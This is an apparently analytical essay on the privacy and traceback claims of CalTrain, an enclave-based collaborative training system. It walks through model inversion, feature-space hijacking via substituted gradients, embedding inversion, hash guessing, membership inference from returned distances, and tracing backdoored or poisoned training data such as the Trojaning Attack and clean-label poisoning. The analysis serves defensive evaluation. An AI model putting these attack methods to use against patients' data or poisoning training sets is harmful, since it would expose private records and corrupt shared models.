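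CalTrain relies on the same argument but has many users. Every contributor has a valid key and receives the FrontNet, so a single accomplice among them could give the operator everything it lacks. Gu and colleagues expect contributors not to share the full model with the operator, because that could expose their own data. But they also expect malicious contributors and intruders, and an intruder has no reason to protect a hospital's data.

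*Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) describes a model inversion attack in which attackers collect pairs of images and features, train a decoder to convert features back into images, and then apply it to somebody else's features. A contributor with the FrontNet can make these pairs from its own scans.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, trained the decoder on only 4,096 pairs, without access to the weights of the network under attack. Their system first translates the features into the compressed format of an image generator, which gives a blurry result, and then sharpens it in one step with a model based on Stable Diffusion. They tested it on 1,000 new pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When the features came from an early part of ResNet-50, a classifier correctly identified 71.3% of the rebuilt pictures.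 The figure was 36.8% for features from near the end of the network, closer to where CalTrain takes its fingerprints. Even the early features had passed through ten convolutional layers, compared with three at CalTrain's boundary.

The rebuilt pictures are only approximate, because different images can produce the same features. A simple decoder returns roughly the average of those images, which is blurry. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, instead predict the range of images that fit the features, pick one at random, and use the features again to guide a generator that fills in the detail. Across five vision networks, this produced more realistic images than earlier methods. It also did better on features altered by compression or a privacy defence, usually by a wider margin. But some of the detail is made up, so an attacker who rebuilt a scan this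 way could probably recognise the body part and the general anatomy but couldn't be sure that a small spot was really there.

Both experiments attacked finished networks, whereas CalTrain's operator collects features while the weights are still changing. A decoder made for one epoch's FrontNet may work less well on features from another. This mismatch probably gives little protection late in training, when the weights change slowly. The operator also gets several chances to reconstruct each scan, since every epoch produces another set of features from a slightly rotated or distorted version of it.

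An operator without an accomplice has a harder task. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) concludes, from reasoning rather than experiment, that hiding a model's first layer appears to be enough to stop certain inversion attacks. However, the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker can't query the hidden layers and first builds an approximation of them. CalTrain's operator is well placed to do this because it holds the real BackNet, the features and the labels. It could train a substitute FrontNet on similar public images until the BackNet classified them correctly. Gu and colleagues didn't test this or any other reconstruction attack.

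### Steering the hidden layers

The operator can also influence what the FrontNet learns. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed this for split learning, in which each hospital runs the early layers on its own computer and a server runs the rest. Their feature-space hijacking attack requires no accomplice and no knowledge of the hidden layers' weights or design, only a set of images of the same general kind as the private ones. CalTrain has the same structure as split learning, with an enclave in place of the hospital's computer.

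The server uses these images to train its own encoder, which turns images into features, and a decoder that reverses it. It also trains a discriminator D to distinguish the encoder's features from those the hospital sends. It then stops returning the real gradient of the classification error and instead sends the gradient of

log(1 − D(f))

where D(f) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the hospital's features f came from the server's encoder. The hidden layers learn to lower this quantity, which they do by producing features more like the encoder's. Eventually the two kinds are so similar that the server's decoder works on the hospital's features too.

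Pasquini and colleagues recovered accurate copies of private images this way, including faces. The results were almost as good when the server's faces came from a different collection with a different mix of ages and ethnicities, and tests on photographs of skin lesions gave consistent results. Across the four split points they tried, hiding more layers slowed the attack but barely affected the final images. This is a problem for CalTrain, which responds to leaking features by moving more layers into the enclave.

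The attack seems to fit CalTrain closely. The BackNet runs on the operator's machine, so the operator can replace ∂L/∂f with any values, and Gu and colleagues describe no check on the returned gradient. Training also lasts long enough for the attack. Pasquini and colleagues needed about 1,000 training steps for handwritten digits and 3,000 for celebrity faces, and 12 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch take nearly 4,700 steps.

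CalTrain's contributors have a better chance of noticing this attack than hospitals in split learning, which never hold the whole network. The contributors can download the model after each epoch and check its accuracy, which might drop if the FrontNet has stopped learning the real task. The operator could hide this by training the BackNet on the hijacked features in the normal way, using the labels it already has. The exposure test might also miss the attack, because the operator's target features don't have to look like pictures. Pasquini and colleagues got around a similar defence, which penalises statistical dependence between images and features, by designing target features that satisfied it.

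Freezing the early layers would stop the operator from steering them, but only if contributors froze them before the attack took effect. Contributors could start with layers already trained on public images and never update them. But if those layers were public, the operator could use them to train a decoder.

Having the enclave check the outside work would be safer. In *Tempo* (Xu and Fang, 2024), the enclave manages every layer and sends out only matrix multiplications, which take most of the computing time. Before sending two matrices A and B to a GPU, the enclave shuffles their rows and columns and multiplies them by random factors. When the product returns, the enclave unscrambles it to get C. It then picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks that Cr = A(Br), which takes far less work than computing the whole product. Repeating this check a few times would almost certainly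 catch a GPU that returned a false gradient. Tempo trained networks 4.37 times faster on average than an enclave alone. However, the random factors are all positive, so zeros remain zeros and negative numbers remain negative, and the scrambled data reveals more than properly encrypted data would.

In *3LegRace*, Niu, Ali and Avestimehr (2022) divide the data itself. The enclave processes a simplified version that captures the main structure of the images and features, and a GPU processes the remainder with a little added noise. Training this way was 7.6 times faster than training in an enclave alone. The noise gives a differential privacy guarantee, and much less of it is needed than for the full data because the most informative part never leaves the enclave.

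### Half-trained models

The downloads that help contributors check for tampering also weaken CalTrain's defence against an attack that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network classifies as real. A malicious hospital could use this method to find out what another hospital's images of some class look like. It would use the shared model as the second network and adjust its generator until the model classified the fakes as the target class with high confidence. Between rounds, the hospital would add fakes to the training data under a different label. The model would then learn finer differences between fake and real images, making its output more useful for improving the generator in the next round.

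Gu and colleagues point out that CalTrain's contributors can't interfere with training after they submit their data, which does prevent them from adding new fakes between rounds. They also argue that a classifier can't distinguish real images from fake ones. But Pasquini and colleagues explain that the classifier's confidence in the target class serves the same purpose, so the attack doesn't need a separate real-or-fake test. Of Gu and colleagues' arguments, the downloads contradict only the last, that the attack needs continuous updates.

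Still, a GAN attack on CalTrain would probably be weak. Pasquini and colleagues ran their version for 10,000 training steps, with one malicious participant and ten honest ones. A contributor to CalTrain's 12-epoch run would get only 12 copies of the model and couldn't influence any of them. Like model inversion, the attack would also produce typical examples of a class.

The greater danger is that a dishonest contributor can download a new FrontNet after every epoch and pass it to the operator. Contributors could prevent this by running the exposure and accuracy tests in an enclave and releasing only the scores. But they would still receive the FrontNet at the end of training, and an operator that had saved the features could then start decoding them.

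### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU removes the main reason for the split because the whole network can run inside the protected environment. The operator sees no readable features and can't replace the gradients, and the labels can stay encrypted too. Contributors have to trust the GPU's attestation, the GPU driver and the operating system of the confidential virtual machine.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput when running a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single H100. The loss comes mainly from encrypting data sent between the CPU and the GPU, and from a delay each time the CPU starts a job on the GPU. Larger batches and longer inputs reduce the percentage loss because the GPU does more arithmetic for each transfer.

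Loading a model adds more overhead, because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, switched one H100 between three language models and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. Training largely avoids this overhead because it keeps one model on the GPU for a long time, but it needs a steady supply of new examples, which must also be encrypted. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimate that encrypting the input images on the main processor took 8.6% of the training time for ResNet-50 and 6.2% for the larger ResNet-101. Those runs used two GPUs, but the step is the same with one. Their encryption software ran at less than half the speed Nvidia reports for its own, so the real share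 may be lower.

Training on several GPUs can be much slower. In the usual method, each GPU has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then combine their gradients by passing them around a ring in pieces, and each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. Combining one bundle of gradients on n GPUs takes 4(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. On four GPUs, ResNet-50 has five bundles per training step and needs 60 rounds. GPT-2 XL, a language model, has 142 bundles and needs 1,704 rounds.

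Lee and colleagues estimate that a protected training step on four GPUs takes 3.29 times as long as an unprotected one for ResNet-50 and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, rising to 81.8 times for GPT-2 XL on eight GPUs. Larger bundles help a lot because each bundle adds a fixed overhead. Lee and colleagues report that increasing the bundle size from 44 to 430 megabytes reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs to about three times. However, they also report that this change made protected training 7.31 times faster, which would only reduce the slowdown from 41.6 to 5.7 times. Another method, which divides the model among the GPUs so that each exchange is smaller, took 21% longer with protection on two GPUs.

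These are estimates because Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. Lee and colleagues instead added their own GPU encryption code to ordinary training. On a single H100, training times with this code were within 16% of those with Nvidia's protection for the two ResNets, and closer for the language models. They had no real multi-GPU system to compare with, and built-in encryption hardware could make the exchanges much faster.

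Nvidia's GPUs differ by generation in what they protect. The H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. According to Chrapek and colleagues, it also leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unprotected, so secure traffic between H100s has to go through the host. For H100s in separate virtual machines, this limits the transfer rate to about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. The B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts both its memory and NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues couldn't measure how much this slows it down in 2025 because no cloud company offered B100s with confidential computing switched on.

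An image classifier like CalTrain's fits easily on a single H100, so a group of hospitals training one today has little reason to run part of it outside the enclave. Groups training large language models may still need many GPUs, and whether they can afford protected training could depend on the hardware generation and bundle size they choose.

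## The record that links each training example to its contributor

The weights of a trained model don't show which hospital supplied which scan. CalTrain therefore makes a linkage record for every training example. Gu and colleagues write this record as Ω = [F, Y, S, H], where F is the fingerprint taken just before the softmax layer, Y is the training label, S is the contributor, and H is the example's hash.

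### Making and using the record

After training, a second enclave loads the whole network, including the layers that ran outside the first enclave, and fingerprints each example with a single forward pass. Training took 12 epochs, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that needs roughly twice as much arithmetic, so fingerprinting takes about 1/36 as much arithmetic as training. Memory is a bigger problem. Gu and colleagues tested traceback on VGG-Face, a face classifier with almost 135 million parameters according to *VGG16*, a software guide from the Swiss research institute Idiap. At 4 bytes each, the parameters take up about 540 megabytes, over four times an enclave's protected memory in 2018, so encrypted pages would have had to move in and out constantly.

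A hospital that notices a wrong prediction runs the scan through its copy of the model to get a fingerprint, then sends the fingerprint and the predicted label to an online database of linkage records. The database uses Y to limit the search to examples with that label, finds the closest fingerprints, and uses S to identify their contributors, who hand over the original scans. A contributor can't substitute a different scan, because its hash wouldn't match H. But honest contributors have to keep the exact files they uploaded, since even saving a scan with different compression changes the hash.

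Fingerprints take up almost all the storage. In the VGG-Face test, each fingerprint has 2,622 numbers, which take up about 10.5 kB at 4 bytes per number. A typical hash adds 32 bytes, and the label and source add a few more. The whole VGG-Face training set of 2.6 million images would need about 27 GB, which fits on a laptop.

### What a fingerprint contains

The fingerprint's length of 2,622 comes from the number of people in the VGG-Face training set. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who built both the set and the network, report this number in *Deep Face Recognition*. The network's last three layers are fc6, fc7 and fc8. *How Transferable are CNN-based Features for Age and Gender Classification?* (2016) explains that fc8 does the classification, with one output per person. *Cross-Domain Face Verification* (2016) confirms that these 2,622 outputs are the values before softmax, while fc6 and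 fc7 each have 4,096. So the fingerprint comes from the class-score layer. This is also true of CalTrain's ten-layer network for CIFAR-10, which passes ten numbers to softmax, one for each class.

A fingerprint is therefore a list of how strongly the network associates an image with each class. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image scores of 6, 2 and 3. Normalising divides each score by the length of the vector, √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, and gives (0.86, 0.29, 0.43). This keeps the proportions between the scores but discards their overall size, which affects the network's confidence. Scores of 12, 4 and 6 would give the same fingerprint, although softmax gives the top class 94% confidence for the first set and 99.7% for the second.

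An operator can read some of this information without any attack. Contributors agree to reveal one label per example, but the fingerprint also shows how the example scored on every other class. For a face, the highest scores show which of the 2,622 people the network matches it to most closely. In a model that sorts scans by disease, a high score for a second disease could point to a condition that the hospital never disclosed. An operator could work out which position in the fingerprint belongs to each class by checking which position tends to have the highest score among examples with that label.

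The fewer classes a model has, the less its fingerprints reveal. A classifier with only "tumour" and "clear" produces two numbers, and normalising reduces them to a single point on a circle. That point reveals little about a scan, but it also provides little information for traceback. A designer could take fingerprints from fc7 instead, as Idiap does for face recognition. Each would take up 16.4 kB and preserve at least as much detail about the image, because the network computes the class scores from fc7's output.

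### What the record proves

If the hardware is secure, a matching hash shows that this exact file reached the enclave under the named contributor's key. It also shows that the file was in the training set, provided the second enclave received the same files as the first. Contributors would need attestation to confirm that it did.

The proof also depends on nobody changing the record later. Gu and colleagues use an enclave to protect the records as they are made but describe no protection for the database that stores them. An operator who could edit the database might replace one hospital's name with another's. The enclave could prevent this by signing each record, and a signed hash of the complete list would expose deletions.

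The record doesn't prove that the example was harmful or that it changed the model. The enclave computes the fingerprint F after training and could also compute one for a scan the model had never seen. An example changes the weights through its gradients during training, and the record doesn't store them. If the model already classifies a scan correctly and confidently, the scan produces a tiny gradient and has almost no further effect, but its record doesn't show this. Y gives the example's label but doesn't show whether that label was right.

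### Rebuilding images with an accomplice

CalTrain's third claim is that the stored fingerprints reveal nothing useful. This depends on hiding the early layers from the operator and the fingerprints from the contributors.

One dishonest contributor can remove both barriers by giving its copy of the early layers to the operator. The operator then has the complete network and can train a decoder for fingerprints, just as it could for intermediate features. Alternatively, the operator could send the fingerprints to the contributor, who already has the network.

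The query procedure gives more people the means to do this, because anyone investigating a wrong prediction has to compute a fingerprint, which requires either the whole model or a service that returns its class scores. If a hospital shares the model with its clinics or sells access to it, the operator may not need an accomplice among the contributors.

Researchers had rebuilt faces from this kind of data before CalTrain. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained a network to reconstruct face images from templates, the vectors that recognition systems store in place of photographs. They assumed no knowledge of the recognition network's internals.

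The closest test of CalTrain's fingerprints used class scores from classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to produce natural-looking pictures that matched a given set of scores. The rebuilt images, 64 pixels wide, generally kept the colours, textures and backgrounds of the originals. They lost left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects and sometimes their number. An earlier method had recovered colours and textures but often made the objects unrecognisable, so the scores contained more detail than it could extract.

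Teterwak and colleagues rebuilt images more faithfully from a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. Four people compared 64 pairs of rebuilt images and judged the one from the resistant classifier closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Contributors who train their joint model to resist such inputs might therefore make its fingerprints more revealing.

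These experiments differ from CalTrain in two ways. Teterwak and colleagues used scores that still showed the network's confidence, and they tested images that the classifier hadn't trained on, whereas CalTrain fingerprints its own training images. A network that has fitted its training images closely may give similar scores to every image in a class, which would leave less detail about each one. But the results contradict the general claim that images can't be rebuilt from this layer.

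For faces, such an attack now needs only modest hardware. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, started with a public generator called Arc2Face, trained on 42 million images to draw faces from one recognition model's embeddings (vectors that represent an input). They added a single linear layer that converts another model's embeddings into the kind Arc2Face expects, and trained it by running 60,000 photographs through both models. The experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, and the attack outperformed earlier methods on three sets of faces. The attacker only needs to submit photographs to the target model and read the embeddings it returns. An accomplice in CalTrain would give the attacker more access than that by providing the whole network. More accurate recognition models were also more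 vulnerable.

### Inversion without the network

An operator with no accomplice has to invert fingerprints without running the network that made them. This used to be a serious obstacle even for text. The vec2text method uses one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. This second step embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding, so it requires access to the encoder, the network that produced the target.

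With that access, the method can recover short texts exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested it on two current commercial encoders and an older public one, using 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, it recovered 47.4% of the prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's encoder and 14.8% from the public one. The prompts were often questions with stock phrasing, so the rates for clinical notes could be very different.

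Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for the encoder. Their method, vec2vec, assumes that different text encoders arrange meanings in similar patterns, even though their vectors look unrelated. The attacker has a pile of embeddings from an unknown encoder and another pile, made from different texts, from an encoder it can run. It trains a translator between them with three main goals:

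- Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from real ones in the known encoder's space.
- An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

The attacker can then use any inversion method that works for the known encoder. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 corporate emails and used a language model to compare the rebuilt text with the originals. By this measure, the rebuilt text revealed information about up to 80% of the emails for some pairs of encoders. They also tried to identify diseases in patient records by finding the ten disease names closest to each translated embedding. When the two encoders were built on different base models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation.

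The translator needs many embeddings. With a million from the unknown encoder, 92% of translations were closer to the right embedding than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. This fell to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Four hospitals might have tens of thousands of scans between them, which is near the point where the method starts to work. But later methods may be less demanding. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the compute-intensive, unstable training with a simple linear map, built by matching landmarks in the two sets.

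It is unclear how well any of this would work on CalTrain's fingerprints. The text encoders all learn to place similar meanings close together, but a classifier's scores depend on its list of classes, and two hospital groups could choose different lists. Translation was also much weaker for CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. Even with text inputs, between 0% and 72% of translated embeddings landed closest to the right one, depending on the other encoder. But CalTrain's operator knows more than vec2vec's attacker, since it has the label of every example and the later layers of the network.

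The nearest equivalent for faces is *GMoE-FTI*, in which Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one face generator on templates from five kinds of recognition model and tested it on seven models not used in training. They report that this raised the rate at which recognition systems accepted the rebuilt faces by an average of 40% over earlier methods. This is surprising because Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that even two models trained by the same method can arrange faces differently, which is why they needed a converter for each one. Earlier methods do badly on unfamiliar templates, so a large improvement could still leave many failures. The system accepts at most 1,024 numbers, so it would need changes to read VGG-Face fingerprints.

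In CalTrain's original design, an operator without an accomplice has less reason to attack the fingerprints, because it has already seen the intermediate features of every image in every epoch. The later layers compute the class scores from features like these, so the scores can't contain any detail about an image that the features they came from lacked. The fingerprints become a much greater concern when the whole network runs on a confidential GPU, because the operator then sees no features. They also matter if an intruder steals the database long after training.

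### Matching hashes by trial

The same input always gives the same hash, so an attacker who can't reverse a hash can still hash guesses until one matches. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide for software that lets people reveal parts of a digital credential, gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which an attacker could find in at most 83 attempts.

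Gu and colleagues describe H only as a hash of the example. A medical scan has too many possible pixel values to guess, so the hash protects it from anyone without a copy. But an insurer with a copy of a patient's scan could hash it and look for a match, which would confirm that the scan was in the training set and show which hospital supplied it. Hashing protects tables of patient data much less. A record with one of 83 ages, one of two sexes and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes has only 166,000 possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second.

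Plain hashes also make embedding inversion more dangerous. An attacker who rebuilds a short text from its fingerprint normally can't tell whether every word is right. With the hash, the attacker can test the text and small variations of it, and know for certain when one is correct.

The usual solution is to add a random value, called a salt, before hashing:

H = hash(r ‖ x)

where x is the example, r is the salt and ‖ means joining the two together. The result is a commitment, which hides the example but lets its owner prove later what it was. IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), a draft internet standard for digital credentials, uses this method. Its verifiers can't guess undisclosed values, but they can recompute the hash once the holder reveals a value. OpenWallet Foundation Labs recommends a salt of at least 128 bits, generated separately for each value. To test even one guess about a patient, an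 attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

In CalTrain, the enclave could generate each salt and send it encrypted to the contributor. During an investigation, the contributor would hand over both the scan and the salt. The contributor couldn't substitute another scan, because finding a different pair with the same hash is impractical. The hash should also cover the label and the source, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

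Salting protects only H. An attacker who has the model and the database can still run a guessed training example through the network and compare its fingerprint with F. Adding a different random value to each fingerprint would hide it but would also destroy the distances that traceback relies on, so the fingerprints have to stay secret.

### What repeated queries reveal

Someone who never sees the database may still be able to reconstruct fingerprints by querying it. This is possible if the database returns distances, which Gu and colleagues print beneath each match in their published examples. Fingerprints have length one, so the distance d between a query q and a stored fingerprint F satisfies

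q · F = 1 − d²/2

where q · F is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For example, suppose the stored fingerprint is (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) returns a distance of 0.894, and 1 − 0.894²/2 gives 0.6, the first number. A query of (0, 1) gives the second. In general, 2,622 suitably different queries reveal a fingerprint of 2,622 numbers. *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search* (2016) describes a similar attack that needs only estimated distances.

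Users compute their own fingerprints and upload them, so the database can't verify that a query came from a real image. But it returns only the closest matches, so an attacker would have to start with a query that finds the target and then change it slightly for each new query. Because these queries are so similar, small rounding errors in the distances affect the answer more.

An attacker may need far fewer queries than there are numbers in the fingerprint. Tan and Zhou (2019), in *Do Not Return Similarity*, studied face-recognition systems that show users a similarity score after a failed login. The numbers in a face embedding are strongly related, so 53 distances were enough to recover a 128-number embedding almost exactly, and 39 were enough for a 512-number one. Tan and Zhou then trained a generator to turn embeddings into photographs, and the recognition model accepted about 94% of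 these as the right person. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) recovered recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, without knowledge of the embeddings or the model.

A single query can reveal private information. A former employer with a copy of someone's scan can compute its fingerprint and submit it with the expected label. A distance of almost zero strongly suggests that the scan was in the training set, and S identifies the hospital that contributed it. This form of membership inference usually gives a far clearer answer than one based on a model's confidence. Differentially private training wouldn't prevent it, because that method limits what the model reveals about a training example, while the fingerprint comes directly from the example.

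The database would be safer inside an enclave that accepts images instead of fingerprints, computes the fingerprints itself, and limits the number of queries. If the enclave returned sources without distances, membership would be harder to infer, because every query has a closest match whether or not the queried image is in the database.

An operator could still watch which encrypted records the enclave reads. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) explains that records returned by the same search tend to have similar content, so an observer can gradually learn which ones belong together. The enclave can hide which records match by reading every fingerprint in the class for each query. For VGG-Face, which has about 1,000 images per person, that is about 10.5 megabytes per query.

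## Finding the poisoned or mislabelled examples behind a wrong prediction

CalTrain's fourth claim is that the training examples closest to a misclassified input caused the error. Gu and colleagues reason that images with similar fingerprints activate similar features in the network.

### How the search works

Within the predicted class, the database ranks the training examples by how far their fingerprints are from F′, the fingerprint of the misclassified input:

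d = √( Σⱼ (F′ⱼ − Fⱼ)² )

where F is the stored fingerprint of a training example and j runs over its numbers. The smallest distances come first.

Suppose a network sorts scans into "tumour" and "clear", so each fingerprint has a tumour score and a clear score. A doctor reports a tumour scan that the model called "clear". The scan has a small white square in one corner. Its scores were 3 and 4, which normalise to (0.6, 0.8). The database holds five scans:

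| Scan | Label | Hospital | Fingerprint | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | B | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.12 |
| 2 | clear | B | (0.47, 0.88) | 0.15 |
| 3 | tumour | A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.28 |
| 4 | clear | A | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.36 |
| 5 | clear | C | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.63 |

The search drops scan 3 because of its label. The two closest remaining scans both came from hospital B. The hospital hands over the originals, and the investigators find white squares on two more tumour scans.

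If they had asked for three matches, hospital A would also have had to disclose scan 4, an ordinary clear scan. Gu and colleagues show nine matches per query in their examples but don't say how many an investigator should request or how far away a match can be before it stops counting.

Searching only the predicted class saves time and suits attacks that plant examples under the label the attacker wants. But examples in another class can also cause an error. Suppose every tumour scan from hospital C came from a machine that prints a bright line on the image. The model may learn to rely on the line and classify tumours without it as "clear". The scans that caused this error are labelled "tumour", so the search misses them.

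### The VGG-Face experiment

Gu and colleagues tested the search on the Trojaning Attack, whose designers had released a backdoored face-recognition model and the poisoned images used to retrain it. The attacker starts with a trained model and inverts it to design a trigger that the model responds to. The attacker then stamps the trigger on faces from unrelated datasets and retrains the model to identify all of them as the same person. In the released model, that person is A.J. Buckley, one of the 2,622 people in VGG-Face, and the trigger sits in the bottom right corner of the picture.

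Gu and colleagues fingerprinted the poisoned training images, the original training images of Buckley, and a set of test images carrying the trigger. They then reduced each fingerprint to two numbers with locally linear embedding, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and plotted the results. As traceback requires, the triggered test images largely overlapped with the poisoned training images, and the ordinary images of Buckley had a different distribution.

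They then published three queries in detail. Each was a face with the trigger that the model identified as Buckley, and each came with its nine nearest training images:

| Person in the query | Poisoned | Mislabelled | Genuine images of Buckley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridley Scott | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleanor Tomlinson | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A.J. Buckley | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The Ridley Scott query worked as intended, since every match was a poisoned image.

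The Buckley query returned only innocent images because the model's answer was right. The model should recognise Buckley with or without a trigger, and his own photographs matched the query better than poisoned photographs of other people did. The result still shows that an input with a trigger doesn't always have poisoned neighbours. A fingerprint reflects everything in the picture, and here the face evidently outweighed the trigger. An investigator who started from this image because the stamp looked suspicious would have requested nine innocent files.

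Eleanor Tomlinson's picture matched six poisoned images and three photographs of women that VGG-Face mislabels as Buckley. The trigger accounts for the poisoned matches. The other three probably appeared because the network represents her face as similar to those women's. Gu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of bad data caused the error, but they didn't check by retraining the model with either kind removed. The trigger was enough to make the model classify Ridley Scott as Buckley with no mislabelled images among the matches, so the mislabelled images may have had no effect on Tomlinson's result.

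The three women led Gu and colleagues to inspect the whole Buckley class by hand, and they found that about a third of the images they could still open showed somebody else. The search succeeded in uncovering a problem that nobody had been looking for, but a random pick from this class would also often have found bad data. All 18 matches for Scott and Tomlinson were bad, a much higher rate than one in three. However, the poisoned images raise the rate for random picks by an unknown amount.

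Gu and colleagues say that CalTrain finds poisoned and mislabelled data accurately and precisely. Their evidence is the plot and the three queries, which they chose as representative, and they link to the complete results online. The paper gives no detection rate (the share of bad examples that the search finds) or false-alarm rate.

The experiment also covers only one attack on one model, which Gu and colleagues downloaded with the backdoor already in it, so CalTrain never trained on the poisoned images. A CalTrain contributor would struggle to carry out this attack, because contributors submit their data before the joint model exists and can't retrain it afterwards. They would have to design the trigger on a similar public model, or use a simple mark such as the white square. A trigger designed to provoke a strong response is probably easier to find through fingerprints than a simple mark.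 It also helps that each fingerprint in the experiment has 2,622 numbers, while one from a hospital's two-class model would have only two.

### Errors that nobody planted

A search for the closest examples always finds some. If hospital B's two scans were missing from the table above, scan 4 from hospital A would rank first, at a distance of 0.36, and the procedure would not show investigators that this scan was unrelated to the error.

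Models make many mistakes without any poisoning. CalTrain's larger CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 17% of its test images, roughly 1,700, and the search would return neighbours for each one whether or not poisoned data caused the mistake. Investigators could reduce the number of false leads by measuring how far correctly classified inputs usually are from their nearest neighbours and ignoring matches much farther away than that. But an ordinary error can also have close neighbours. For example, a blurred tumour scan may look very much like a correctly labelled tumour-free scan.

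It would help to know whether an attack caused an error before looking for someone to blame. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a traceback method that assumes the investigator already knows this. They acknowledge that the method can't identify the attackers from an ordinary error. They also adapted it to distinguish the two kinds of error and tested it on 50 of each. It correctly classified 96% of the errors caused by attacks and 98% of the others.

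These rates are less impressive if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reported errors come from attacks. The test would correctly flag 96 of these and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 ordinary errors, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Honest contributors also look suspicious if they supply many examples from the predicted class. If hospital A provided 80% of the "clear" scans, it would probably provide most of the neighbours for any scan wrongly called "clear", whatever caused the error. Jia and colleagues saw a similar effect in federated learning with 80 honest contributors and 20 malicious ones. When they scored contributors only by their influence on the misclassified input, they wrongly accused nine or ten honest ones in each of three attacks on CIFAR-10.

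They solved this by scoring every contributor a second time on an unrelated input with the same label. Honest contributors with many examples of that label scored highly on both inputs, while attackers scored highly only on the misclassified one. This removed all the false accusations in those three tests. CalTrain's investigators could similarly search for the neighbours of a few scans that the model correctly called "clear". If hospital A dominates those results too, its presence among the neighbours of the misclassified scan is only weak evidence against it.

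Unbalanced classes also cause tracing errors in central training. Jia and colleagues took 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, unevenly distributed across classes, and poisoned 10% of them to target one of the larger classes. An earlier traceback method, which repeatedly clusters the training examples and discards clean groups, found all of the roughly 2,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 3,500 clean ones, or 18.9% of the clean images.

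### Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, the planted images have correct labels, so an investigator who receives them may see nothing wrong. Whether the search finds them at all depends on how the attack works.

Some attackers use feature collisions. They take a picture of a cat, alter it slightly until its features resemble those of a particular dog picture, and leave the label "cat" in place. A model trained on enough of these pictures may classify that dog as a cat. CalTrain's search seems well suited to this attack, because the poisoned pictures have features similar to the misclassified dog's and carry the label the model predicted. The features may match less closely if training changes them a lot after the attacker has designed the pictures.

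An older defence uses the same weakness without waiting for a wrong prediction. A poisoned cat picture lies among dog pictures, so the defender can find and remove it by checking whether most of its neighbours have a different label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* reported in 2019 that this removed nearly all the poisoned images from two leading attacks of the time, and few clean ones.

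Witches' Brew, a later attack, adds a faint pattern to the poisoned images so that their gradients push the model towards the attacker's chosen error. The poisoned images don't need to have similar features to the target, so a neighbour search could miss them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested several detection methods on this attack with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. One method, activation clustering, divides each class into two groups by their features and treats the smaller as poisoned. It found 93.4% of the poisoned images, but only 2.1% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged about 22,000 images, nearly half the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 0.25% of the images were poisoned. The method found 55.2% of these, but only 0.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, hardly better than picking at random.

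The same experiments show that a poisoned image isn't necessarily a cause of the error. Li, Li and colleagues' own gradient-based method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The attack never succeeded after they retrained the model without the images the method flagged, but it always succeeded when they instead removed the other 80.6% of the poisoned images. The comparison is slightly uneven because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have contributed, but most of the poisoned images seem to have had no effect on the attack.

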